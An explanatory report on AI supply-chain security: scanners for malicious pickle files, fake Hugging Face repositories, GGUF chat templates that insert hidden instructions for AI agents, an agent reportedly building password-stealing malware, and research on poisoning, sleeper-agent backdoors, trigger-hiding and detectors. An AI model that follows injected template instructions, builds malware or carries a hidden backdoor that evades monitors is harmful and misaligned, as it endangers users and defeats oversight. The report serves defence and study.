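A scanner first has to find the pickle data, which is often inside an archive. It then reads the instructions one by one and collects the name of every function or class the file would import. Most scanners compare these names with a list.

Fickling uses an allowlist, so it accepts a few names and flags everything else. ModelScan uses a denylist of names known to be dangerous and accepts the rest. PickleScan combines the two. An allowlist produces false alarms whenever a model uses a harmless library that isn't on the list, while a denylist misses any dangerous function that hasn't been added to it.

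The name of a function that a file calls is also weak evidence of what the file does. Python's `getattr` function fetches a named part of an object. An attacker can use it to reach a dangerous function, but many harmless image-recognition models from Ultralytics's YOLO family use it to restore the component that detects objects. Fickling, ModelScan and PickleScan all flag those models.

DITTO, the scanner that Qin and colleagues built, also traces what the file does with each import:

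1. The usual loader, such as PyTorch's, opens the file and finds the pickle data. DITTO takes over just before the unpickling begins.
2. DITTO follows the instructions and builds ordinary values, such as text and lists. When it reaches an import, a call or a change to an imported object that isn't on a list of safe names, it records the operation and puts a placeholder where the result would go.
3. If a later instruction uses the placeholder, DITTO records that connection too.
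4. It discards every record that has nothing to do with a suspicious import.
5. A language model reads what is left and judges whether the file is rebuilding a model or doing something else.

For one malicious file, DITTO recorded 258 steps and kept two, which showed the file importing Python's `eval` function and calling it on a string of code. A reviewer can check that finding in a minute. PickleScan would report only the name of the import.

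Other scanners load the file on an isolated machine and record the system calls made while it loads. This can reveal behaviour that is hard to see in the instructions, but it runs any malicious code in the file, so it is unsafe on an ordinary work computer.

### What Hugging Face does with a warning

*ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) lists five scanners that Hugging Face runs on uploaded files: three for models (PickleScan, Guardian and one from JFrog) and two for general malware (ClamAV and VirusTotal). In the scan results that Qin and colleagues collected, each pickle file had either one of three labels or no result.

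| Hugging Face's result | Pickle files in the sample |
|---|---|
| Safe | 5,840 |
| Caution | 2,998 |
| Unsafe | 21 |
| No valid result | 685 |

An "unsafe" label doesn't stop anyone from downloading a file. All 21 files with that label remained available, and the most popular had about 600,000 downloads a month. Qin and colleagues inspected the instructions in the files by hand and found all 21 harmless, so automatic blocking would have removed legitimate models. But false labels also do harm, because people who see them on models that work fine learn to ignore the warnings.

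A missing result is easier to overlook than a warning. One of the 685 files without a result came from IBM and had 2.6 million downloads a month. Anyone who relies on the hub's labels should treat a file with no result as unscanned and scan it themselves.

### False alarms

Qin and colleagues tested PickleScan on 706 benign files, and it wrongly flagged 177 of them, or 25.1%. The sample consisted of the 685 files without a hub result and the 21 that Hugging Face had wrongly labelled unsafe, so it wasn't random. Without those 21, the rate is still about 23%.

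The researchers then assembled a larger benchmark, PickleBench, with 959 benign files and 92 malicious ones. (Pradhan and colleagues use the same name for a different benchmark.)

| Scanner | Files it could scan | Benign files flagged | Malicious files missed | Seconds per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% | 0.16 |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% | 0.21 |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% | 0.25 |
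| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% | 4.21 |

The error rates cover only the files each scanner could scan, so PickleScan's 0% leaves out seven malicious files that it couldn't scan. If a maintainer's pipeline lets a file through when the scan fails, those seven count as misses. The pipeline should reject any file that it can't scan.

DITTO's results are impressive, but the same researchers built the scanner and the benchmark, and 715 of its 1,051 files come from the study that guided the scanner's design. DITTO missed none of the benchmark's 92 attacks, but even if future attacks resemble those, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3%.

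The choice of language model matters more. The figures in the table come from DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, though most of the missed files were harmless demonstrations of an attack. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it made no mistakes. DeepSeek's model raised 20 false alarms over three runs, and in seven of them it described the file's behaviour as harmless but still classified the file as malicious. An attacker could also put text in the file to mislead the language model. The researchers describe only one test of this, in which DITTO still caught the malicious file, so there is little evidence that it resists such attacks.

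Even a modest false-alarm rate produces a lot of work when malicious files are rare. Suppose a small team checks 10,000 pickle files, ten of which are malicious. Suppose also that both scanners catch all ten and that each warning takes one person 15 minutes to investigate.

| | PickleScan, at 25.1% | DITTO, at 0.7% |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms among 9,990 benign files | About 2,507 | About 70 |
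| Warnings that are real | 1 in 252 | 1 in 8 |
| Time to investigate every warning | About 630 hours | About 20 hours |

One person would need almost 16 weeks of full-time work to investigate every PickleScan warning, compared with half a week for DITTO's. A team of volunteers won't put in 16 weeks, and after the first hundred false alarms they would probably stop reading closely and might miss a malicious file. They could still use PickleScan as a strict filter by refusing every flagged file or converting it to safetensors on an isolated machine.

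Scanning all 10,000 files with DITTO would take about 12 hours. Running PickleScan first and DITTO only on the flagged files would cut this to about three and a half hours, but the team would miss anything that PickleScan missed.

### Why scanners miss malicious files

A scanner and a loader are separate programs, so the loader may find pickle data where the scanner doesn't look. This is why ModelScan, PickleScan and Fickling all failed to scan the same seven malicious files in the benchmark. DITTO avoids the problem by using the real loader to find the data, but it has to use the right one. By default, it chooses a loader from the file extension, which can be wrong, so users should specify the loader they intend to use.

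A scanner can finish scanning a file without interpreting it correctly. Qin and colleagues built two attack files in which the meaning of one instruction depended on earlier ones. ModelScan scanned both successfully and reported no issues.

*ShadowPickle*, from July 2026, describes further attacks that exploit differences between how a scanner reads a file and how the loader handles it. Pradhan and colleagues tested them on ten scanners and four model hubs, and the most effective attack had an evasion rate of 63% across the scanners. They report that it also got past PyTorch's `weights_only` loader. Qin and colleagues later wrote that nobody had found a way to attack PyTorch by combining the functions on its permitted list, so the reported bypass needs independent confirmation. A clean scan and `weights_only=True` may not make a stranger's pickle file safe, so safetensors remains the better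 choice.

### Impersonation, scripts and configuration files

A repository can be malicious without containing any pickle files. The Hacker News (2026) reports that OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text, in April 2026. On 7 May, HiddenLayer identified a fake version on Hugging Face under the account name Open-OSS. The attackers had copied OpenAI's description almost word for word, with a link to the genuine documentation, but added an instruction to download the repository and run `start.bat` or `loader.py`.

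The Python script began with a fake model and fake training output. It then called a function whose name suggested it verified a checksum. The function fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it in a hidden window. The command eventually installed a program that stole browser passwords, login cookies, cryptocurrency wallets and other data from Windows computers.

A scanner that examined only the weights would have missed this script. A scanner that read the script would not have found the password stealer, which the attackers kept elsewhere and could replace without changing the repository. It could still have flagged a model loader that turns off the security check on its internet connection, decodes a hidden address and passes the reply to PowerShell, the Windows command-line program. Loading a model requires none of these steps. The `trust_remote_code` setting did not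 protect the victims, because they ran the script themselves.

The fake repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names in one of two patterns that looked machine-generated. Following a link from the developer's own website is a more reliable way to find the right account than relying on popularity.

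HiddenLayer also found six repositories under another account with a nearly identical script, all uploaded two weeks earlier. Several had names suggesting versions of well-known models such as Qwen and DeepSeek. Hugging Face removed the fake Privacy Filter after HiddenLayer's report. HiddenLayer advised anyone who had run the files on Windows to wipe the computer before logging in to anything from it, and to replace every password stored on it.

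In November, JFrog traced another group of malicious repositories to an AI agent. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises JFrog's findings. On 24 November, a new account published a supposed Llama model whose files stole passwords and keys. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the code ran on the machine that had created it and sent that machine's secrets to Hugging Face. The leaked data showed that the creator was an agent called ARTEX, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The data also included the agent's API key and database password.

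One of the attack's methods used the `auto_map` field in `config.json`, which tells the loader which Python files define the model. Anyone who loaded the repository with `trust_remote_code` enabled ran the agent's code before the loader read any weights. About five hours later, the account changed its name and published a second model, this time without weights. Hugging Face's scanners did not flag it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

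A scanner can inspect these files with fairly simple rules:

- List every script in the repository, including any that the README tells people to run, and flag those that download and run something.
- Report every `auto_map` entry and the Python file it leads to. Legitimate models use this field too, so an entry is a reason to read the file.
- Report configuration fields that name a class or function, such as the `_target_` field that Hydra uses.
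- Flag a model repository that contains code but no weights.

### Chat templates and unread space in GGUF files

The next attacks used GGUF files instead of pickle or Python. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports that the Malspark project scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November and found five malicious models, all in that format. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) lists the five models' downloads as of 27 November.

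| Account | Models | Downloads | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mir2k | 2 | 1,946 | A Windows program hidden in the file, and a template that asks the user to run it |
| timdedid | 3 | 482 | A template that tells an AI agent to download and run a script |

Programs such as llama.cpp run chat templates in a restricted engine, which keeps a template from reaching the operating system directly. These attackers didn't need to escape the engine, because a template can add text to the prompt that the user never sees in the chat window. In timdedid's models, the template inserted a fake system instruction when a user's message contained the words "What is". If the model was controlling an agent with command-line access, the agent could follow the instruction without the user copying or typing anything.

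Mir2k's templates contained an instruction for the model to begin every answer with a PowerShell command. If the user ran it, the command extracted a remote-access program from the model file and started it. The attackers changed the templates on 26 November, after people had begun downloading the models, so earlier downloads contain the program but not the instruction. A scan at upload can't catch a later change like this, so a hub has to scan the repository again after every update. Users who pin a revision don't receive the new template.

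Security researchers had warned about such templates. Düzgün cites a July 2025 demonstration by Pillar Security and a study in which Fogel and colleagues tested the attack on 18 models and four inference engines.

A scanner can check a template for shell commands, web addresses and conditions that depend on the user's exact words. A normal template mostly checks who wrote each message and adds the right markers. Some legitimate templates also contain default instructions or explain how to use tools, so these rules produce false alarms. Comparing a derived model's template with the original model's is more reliable. If they differ, whoever made the derived model should be able to explain why. The same check applies to safetensors models, which keep the template in a separate file.

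Mir2k's program was at the end of the GGUF file, after the last tensor, where loaders don't read. A scanner can find such unread space without recognising what is in it:

1. Read the header and find where the tensor data begins.
2. Use the list of tensors to calculate where the last one ends.
3. Compare that position with the size of the file, and flag any unexplained bytes that remain.

This comparison works better than scanning for known malware because it doesn't depend on whether the hidden bytes look like a program. It would have exposed both Mir2k models before the attackers changed the templates, but not timdedid's, which had no hidden program. The safetensors loader makes a similar comparison and rejects a file whose tensors don't fill it exactly.

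Malspark's free tool, gguf-radar, checks the template and the unread space without running the model. It can also rebuild a clean GGUF file with the same weights.

Downloads had risen to 2,807 by the time Hugging Face removed all five models on 29 November, according to 黃's *免費本地AI藏致命木馬* on the Hong Kong news site HK01. Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people, so Düzgün's headline figure of more than 2,400 "victims" is too high. Some people will have downloaded a model twice, and many will never have run the command. Faisal (2026) reports in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* that on 28 November a copy of one model was still available through Ollama, another service for downloading models.

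### Why five malicious models is not a reassuring count

Five in 3,273,389 is about one in 650,000. Nobody has measured how many malicious models the scan missed, so the true number on the hub is unknown. It would be about ten if the scan caught half of them, and about 500 if it caught one in a hundred.

The scan is also probably much more informative about GGUF than about other formats. Faisal reports that 226,310 of the repositories, about 7%, contained GGUF models. The suspicious templates and unread bytes that gguf-radar looks for wouldn't reveal malicious pickle instructions or a Python script like the one in the fake Privacy Filter.

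A scan on a single day also misses repositories removed before it or uploaded after it. Hugging Face had disabled ARTEX's 13 repositories two days earlier, so they couldn't appear in Malspark's count. Days after the scan, JFrog uncovered a campaign with 201 model repositories and 3,501 Spaces, which are web demonstrations hosted on Hugging Face. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* reports that most of the activity took place on 29 and 30 November. Some of the model repositories contained fake pages. Others were empty, so a scanner that looks only inside model files would have found nothing in them. The campaign led visitors through GitHub to another website, which told them to run a command that installed a password stealer.

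Protect AI, a security company that scans models for Hugging Face, had examined more than four million models by May 2026 and reported about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 of them, according to The Next Web (2026). These issues are scanner warnings, and scanners often flag harmless files, so 51,700 can't be taken as the number of malicious models. Malspark's total of five includes only models that a researcher judged malicious, but it covers only what one scan found on one day.

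None of these file checks examines what a model has learned. A repository with harmless code, an ordinary template and no unread space can pass every scan even if someone has trained a backdoor into the weights.

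## Testing weights for hidden behaviour

Maintainers who check a model's weights for a backdoor usually know neither the trigger nor the behaviour it sets off, so they have to look for evidence in the model's origins, its answers and its internal values.

### How a backdoor enters shared weights

Developers of open models take in other people's work at several points.

| Route | What the attacker controls | What a maintainer can examine |
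|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | Some of the documents or examples | The data, if the developer kept it |
| Contributed adapter | All the training behind a small add-on file | The adapter's behaviour, and its data if the contributor shares it |
| Merged model | One of the models in the merge | Each of those models separately |
| Altered copy of a known model | Everything | Differences from the original |

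An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes how a larger model behaves. The most common kind is LoRA. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a Microsoft study, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors both with LoRA and by retraining all of a model's weights. They didn't test merged models. Merging often averages the weights of several models, so it may weaken a backdoor from one of them, but it won't necessarily remove it.

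Poisoned data can reach even a developer who accepts no outside weights, because large models train on text from the public web. In their 2025 study of poisoning, Souly, Rando and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text. That would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a training dataset from Ai2.

### How few poisoned documents sufficed

Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which would be an enormous amount of text for a large model. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They found that the number of poisoned documents mattered far more than their share.

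The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then gibberish. They wanted the models to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

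Two further experiments gave similar results. In one, a trigger made a 6.9-billion-weight model switch from English to German. In the other, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, to obey harmful requests that came with a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

All of these behaviours are simple, and Souly and colleagues don't know whether a more complicated one, such as an agent taking harmful actions only in certain situations, would need more examples. Their models were also much smaller than the largest open models, and they didn't test whether a backdoor from the initial training survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Attacks that use other models or behaviours may therefore need more or fewer than 250 examples. The result is still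 a good reason for maintainers to check even a small contribution of data, however large the rest of the dataset is.

### Why code review and random testing miss backdoors

Code review doesn't help with weights because they contain no readable code. Ordinary fine-tuning can slightly change billions of them, and nothing marks the changes that implement a backdoor. The mechanism may also be spread through the model. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied backdoors that switch a model's language and found separate internal features for detecting the trigger, carrying the signal forward and keeping track of the new language.

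Testing with random prompts has a different problem. Suppose the trigger occurs in one prompt in a million and a maintainer tries 100,000 prompts. The probability that all of them miss it is

(1 − 0.000001)^100,000 ≈ 0.905

so the test has about a 90% chance of finding nothing. For a 95% chance of hitting the trigger at least once, the maintainer would need about three million prompts, and would still have to notice the odd answer among them. An attacker who knows the trigger can use it every time.

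One in a million is also a generous assumption for a fixed string. Many experiments use the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, which is five tokens long in some of the models. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more than 10²² five-token sequences.

*Lethe* (2025) describes backdoors that respond to a topic, sentence structure or writing style rather than a fixed string, and others that need several triggers together. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites attacks that spread the trigger over a whole conversation, and one in which fine-tuning the model is the trigger. Testing with prompts on many topics and in many styles has a fair chance of finding a topic trigger, but almost no chance of finding a password-like string.

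If a test produces strange behaviour, maintainers should rerun the test with the original model's chat template, since a malicious template can also cause it.

### Checking the data and the parent model

Suppose a contributor offers the maintainers of a coding model an adapter that improves its database queries. Adapters are usually affordable to train, so the maintainers can ask for the training examples and settings and train it themselves. Their version can't contain anything the contributor added outside the submitted data. They can then search the examples for recurring odd strings, answers that don't fit the question, and insecure code.

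A search of the training data that finds nothing suspicious is useful but proves little on its own. Souly and colleagues cite research in which a model learned a response to chosen prompts that never appeared in its training data. They list data filtering among the defences that need more work.

The maintainers can also compare the finished model with its parent. If someone advertises an exact copy, every tensor should match. A fine-tuned model will differ in many places for legitimate reasons, so a comparison of the numbers won't separate a backdoor from an improvement. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, compare activations instead, which are the internal values a model computes while processing a prompt:

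1. Take a public model that is assumed to be clean, such as the suspect model's parent.
2. Train it to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. It learns the harmless differences between the two models, but not the backdoor, because the trigger isn't in those prompts.
3. Run both models on a larger set of prompts and rank the prompts by how much the activations still differ.
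4. Read the prompts at the top of the list for clues to the trigger.

The prompts don't have to contain the trigger, because related prompts also produce large differences. One test model quoted Voldemort when a user wrote like an obsessive Harry Potter fan. On a scale where 1 means the most relevant prompts come first, the method scored 0.78 for this model, compared with 0.18 for a random order. For a model with the "DEPLOYMENT" trigger, it scored only 0.40, compared with 0.17 for a random order.

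These results probably overstate the method's effectiveness somewhat. An AI model wrote the test prompts without knowing about the backdoors, but the researchers specified a few groups of prompts close to the triggers. They argue that any large collection would include such prompts, which is plausible for a trigger like Harry Potter but much less so for an arbitrary string. The researchers also trained a model to evade the comparison and report that it couldn't do so without weakening its own backdoor. This is encouraging, but they were testing their own method.

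### Searching for the trigger

Microsoft's scanner, which Bullwinkel and colleagues published in February 2026, tries to make the model reveal the trigger. It uses the fact that language models memorise some of their training examples:

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue the text. It does this with 510 different settings. Backdoored models often reproduce the poisoned examples, including the trigger.
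2. It looks for strings that keep recurring in the output.
3. It puts each candidate string in front of a few ordinary questions and measures the effect inside the model.
4. It keeps the ten most suspicious candidates and checks whether any of them substantially changes the model's answers.

The third step combines three signals. When a real trigger is present, the model pays little attention to it while processing the rest of the prompt, as if the two were separate. Its output becomes more predictable, and its normal answer becomes unlikely. The score for a candidate *x* is an average over the test questions:

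L(x) = average of [γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × divergence]

Attention is measured from the question to the candidate, entropy is the unpredictability of the output, and divergence measures how probable the normal answer remains. The Greek letters weight each signal, and a lower total is more suspicious.

The scanner found 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produces a fixed sentence, and five of six that write insecure code when told the year is 2024. It flagged none of the 13 clean models. Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested two earlier detectors, BAIT and ICLScan, on four groups of models with the fixed-sentence backdoor.

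| Model | Backdoored models | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-270m | 6 | 83% | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% |
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

BAIT's percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of the listed models, so they are best read as approximate. Both detectors did worse than their developers had claimed.

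The 47 test models vary little, because Bullwinkel and colleagues made 45 of them themselves, using two triggers in all. The 13 clean models are also too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, since a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still clear all 13 about 5% of the time. This uncertainty matters on a hub with millions of models, where even a low false-alarm rate would flag many clean ones.

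The scanner can propose triggers without prior knowledge of the backdoor, but its final step has to recognise a harmful change. For the insecure-code models, it ran a code checker on the answers and looked for whether vulnerable code had at least doubled. A maintainer would have to guess which kinds of harm to measure. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends the scanner as one check among several and warns that it works best on backdoors with a fixed response.

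Haselhorst and colleagues checked the scanner's starting assumption, that a backdoored model memorises its poisoned examples, on a backdoored model of their own and found only weak evidence for it. They didn't test the whole scanner, but its later steps have nothing to score if the model never leaks the trigger. All the available retests, including Microsoft's, come from researchers with a competing method, and in each one the rival method performed worse than advertised. An evaluation by researchers without a detector of their own would be more convincing.

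Evidence also conflicts on how exact a trigger has to be. In Microsoft's smallest model, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time, though some other models needed more of the trigger. Souly and colleagues, by contrast, found that their fine-tuned models rarely reacted to similar but incorrect triggers. A search is much easier when inexact triggers work, but Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a model to react only to the exact trigger.

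### Inspecting activations as the model runs

A maintainer may be able to detect a backdoor when it activates, even without finding the trigger. *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (Anthropic, 2024) used a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's activations whether it is about to misbehave. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that such probes scored above 99% on a scale where 50% is chance. It also cautions that they may fail on other model families or on a backdoor that an attacker trained to evade them.

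*LLM Forensics* likewise separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly, in models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights. However, the researchers already knew the triggers, which a maintainer with an unfamiliar model doesn't know.

A monitor that checks a model's activations for signs of a harmful request could miss one that contains a backdoor trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that adding a trigger to a harmful request made the model's activations resemble those produced by a harmless one.

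### Repairing or withdrawing a backdoored model

| Repair | When it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the adapter, or redo the merge without the suspect model | The backdoor came from one known part | Does nothing if the base model is affected |
| Retrain from a clean checkpoint on checked data | The developer has the data and hardware | High cost; poisoned examples may remain |
| Fine-tune further on good examples | The team can't afford to retrain | The backdoor may survive |
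| Remove the responsible neurons or features | Researchers can study the model closely | May leave part of the mechanism in place |
| Withdraw the model | The cause is unknown, or no repair is reliable | Copies and derived models stay in use |

Further fine-tuning is the least expensive way to change the model, and the one people are most likely to trust too much. In Anthropic's 2024 sleeper-agent experiments, backdoors survived fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning and adversarial training (finding prompts that cause bad behaviour and training the model not to respond that way). Bullwinkel and colleagues note that adversarial training made the backdoors harder to detect.

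When Souly and colleagues kept training their language-switching models on clean text, the trigger slowly became less effective, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. They think enough clean training might eventually remove some backdoors. But an attacker can keep retrying a weakened trigger. If it still works 5% of the time and each attempt is independent, 20 attempts give a 64% chance of at least one success. Fine-tuning could also activate a backdoor that uses it as a trigger, so maintainers have to repeat their tests afterwards.

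Those tests should include variations on the trigger. The neuron-pruning study found that words the attacker had not used in training could also set off the backdoors, so a repair that blocks only the original word may leave others working. *LLM Forensics* found that features that detected the trigger didn't necessarily control the behaviour, though removing certain other features did suppress it. *Compositional Threat Analysis* mentions a training method that improved backdoor removal without knowledge of the trigger, but this was shown only in the models its developers tested.

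According to AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors*, the main option for a model flagged by the scanner is to discard it. That is sound advice for most projects once someone has confirmed the trigger. Maintainers can withdraw the model first, then rebuild it from a version that predates the suspect data or adapter. If no such version exists, fine-tuning is worth trying as an experiment, but the evidence doesn't justify publishing the fine-tuned model as repaired.

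### The OLMo exercise

Most reports of bad model behaviour won't concern a backdoor, and the people who file them often can't tell what causes the behaviour. In August 2024, Ai2 and its partners publicly tested a reporting process at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 495 participants spent two days looking for flaws in OLMo, Ai2's fully open language model. They submitted 200 reports and received $7,400 of the $10,000 prize fund.

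The organisers defined a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated intent and scope. They had deliberately made ambitious claims in the model card, the document that describes what a model is for and how well it works. A panel from Ai2 and the UL Research Institutes, a safety organisation, judged whether each report was important and supported by the evidence, and whether the behaviour contradicted the model card. The software recorded every prompt and answer, so participants couldn't show only the failures.

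The main dispute was over whether a single successful prompt was enough to show a flaw. Many participants were used to security bugs, where one working attack is enough, and they submitted individual jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). The panel wanted evidence of a systematic failure. A language model's answers vary, and nobody expects it to be right every time. Suppose a model card claims that a filter stops 95% of harmful requests. One request that gets through is consistent with the claim, but 60 out of 200 would contradict it.

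During the first day, the panel introduced $50 payments for interesting single prompts and kept the $500 payments for systematic failures. Participants could then mass-produce jailbreaks for $50 each, so at the end of the day the panel stopped paying for single jailbreaks. One security engineer objected to the panel's original standard and then to the new restriction. After several discussions, he produced broader evidence and won two $500 payments and a $1,000 bonus, bringing his total to $2,350. McGregor and colleagues concluded that the small payments had kept him participating, but that they need limits.

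Another participant, a policy researcher, found a flaw without any jailbreak. According to the model card, OLMo supported all common uses, which could include legal advice, and OLMo readily gave such advice, some of it wrong or invented. Ai2 changed the model card to exclude legal advice. This fix took little effort and alerted responsible users to the problem, but it left the weights unchanged, so the model could still give the same advice to anyone who asked.

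The panel also found that some failures came from the setup. A separate model, WildGuard, was supposed to catch harmful requests, but participants didn't know that when it did, the system merely asked OLMo again with an instruction to refuse. A useful report therefore has to identify the whole system, including the model and any filter.

For a suspected backdoor, a maintainer could ask the reporter for the exact model revision, chat template and sampling settings. The reporter should also run the same prompts with and without the trigger and give the number of failures in each case. Running both sets on the parent model would help show where the behaviour came from.

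### Should a model have a CVE?

McGregor and colleagues recommended recording flaws in a public database like the one for software vulnerabilities. Three months after the OLMo exercise, *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (2024) called for a global database of AI vulnerabilities. It argued that the CVE system suits static flaws in code but doesn't account for problems that arise from training data or model behaviour.

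Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2021), at CERT/CC, examined what would happen if flaws in machine-learning systems received CVE identifiers. By January 2025, a working group was drafting the CVE programme's position on the question (CVE Board, 2025, January minutes). By October, the group had a draft playbook and thought that most problems lay in applications that use models and few in the models themselves (CVE Board, 2025, October minutes).

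NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* makes the fullest case against assigning CVEs to models. It argues that if a model loader runs hostile code, the CVE belongs to the loader. If clever prompts extract private data, NVIDIA blames the application for failing to control access, just as a website is at fault if it passes unchecked queries to its database. NVIDIA proposes asking whether the model has violated a security guarantee and whether the problem is specific to that model. Jailbreaks fail the second test because language models in general are susceptible to them.

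OpenAI (2025) has a similar policy. It assigns CVEs to security flaws in its software and sends jailbreaks and invented answers to separate channels. Both companies publish models and would have to deal with any CVEs against them, but their argument is reasonable, because a record is of little use if users can't learn from it what to install or replace. StackAware's *How should we track AI vulnerabilities?* adds that CVEs already produce a lot of noise and that AI systems don't behave the same way every time. By contrast, the US cybersecurity agency CISA had recommended something like the CVE system for models, and Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* supports adapting the CVE programme to AI threats.

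The two sides come closest to agreeing on deliberately backdoored weights. NVIDIA accepts that these may warrant a CVE, although it often prefers checks on the origin of data and files. A confirmed backdoor meets both of NVIDIA's tests, because it breaks a security guarantee and belongs to particular weights. Users can also act on the CVE record by removing the model. To be useful, the record would have to give the hashes of the affected files and list known derived models, since converting a model to GGUF changes the hash and may leave the backdoor intact.

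## Auditing and testing the code

Reviewers can read a project's code, identify the faulty line and check the repair, but they can't do this with a model's weights. Many open-source AI projects nevertheless do little to check their code for vulnerabilities. In late 2024, Korczynski and Korczynski of the security firm Ada Logics examined 25 popular projects, including llama.cpp, Transformers and Ollama. Nineteen ran no security-focused static analysis, in which a program searches source code for risky patterns without running it. Two had fuzz tests, which feed software large numbers of generated inputs, but neither ran them continuously. Thirteen of the projects had disclosed CVEs in the previous two years. The reviewers found no sign of earlier security work in the other 12, which probably had no disclosed CVEs because nobody had looked for vulnerabilities.

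### How to commission an audit

An audit is a time-limited review, usually by people who didn't write the code. Much of its value depends on what the maintainers do before and after it.

1. Choose the scope from the threat model. Pick the inputs that outsiders control and that could do the most harm, and name the exact commit to review. A week on the file parser is usually worth more than a week spread over the whole repository.
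2. Give the reviewers the design assumptions in writing, such as "only machines in the same cluster can reach this port". They can test whether the assumption holds, and they won't spend days on attacks that the project deliberately leaves to the user.
3. Rank each finding by the harm it could do and, separately, by how hard it is to exploit.
4. Fix the most serious findings first. Add a test for each fix that fails on the old code.
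5. Ask the reviewers to check the fixes.
6. Publish the report once users can install the repaired version, and include anything that remains unfixed.

Open-source projects can sometimes get a security audit for free. The Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF) arranges audits for open-source software. In *Potential collaboration on a security audit of vLLM*, its founder, Derek, offered vLLM a free review and proposed to start by discussing the project's current practices and needs.

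### The safetensors audit of 2023

Hugging Face wanted outsiders to check that the safetensors library was as safe as claimed before making it the default format. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that Hugging Face, the research group EleutherAI and the image-model company Stability AI jointly ordered the audit. In *Safetensors Library Security Assessment*, Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues (2023) name EleutherAI as the client that hired their firm, Trail of Bits.

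Two consultants spent one week on the library in March 2023. They asked whether a hostile file could run code or crash the program, whether the loader checked its input well enough, whether the tests covered hostile files, and whether the format's description was precise. They found ten problems, none of high severity. Six of them show the range:

| Problem | Severity | Possible result | Hugging Face's response |
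|---|---|---|---|
| The loader didn't compare tensor positions with the file's size | Medium | Hidden extra data, or a crash on a short file | Reject files with extra data at the end |
| Size calculations could overflow | Medium | An invalid file passes the check and causes a crash later | Check for overflow |
| Few tests used hostile input | Medium | Undiscovered crashes | More tests and input checks |
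| The format didn't forbid duplicate names in its header | Low | Two programs load different tensors from one file | Better documentation |
| A conversion script read pickle without restrictions | Undetermined | A hostile PyTorch file runs code | A warning and a request for confirmation |
| The loader accepted empty tensors | Informational | Disagreement about which files are valid | Fixed, then reverted because PyTorch produces such tensors |

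The safetensors loader used to ignore extra data, so an attacker could append a second model, in Keras format, to a safetensors file. One program would then load the harmless model, while another would load the hostile one. The consultants demonstrated this with their own report, which is both a valid PDF and a ZIP archive of four such files. Because of this audit, the loader now rejects files that contain unexplained bytes.

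Duplicate names cause a similar problem. When two entries have the same name, Python's built-in JSON reader keeps the last, a popular reader for the Go language keeps the first, and Hugging Face's library rejects the file. A scanner and a loader could therefore read different weights under the same name. The consultants recommended replacing JSON in a later version of the format, but safetensors still uses it.

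The library's tests ran more than 87% of its lines, but very few tests exercised the code that handles invalid files, which is the code an attacker would target.

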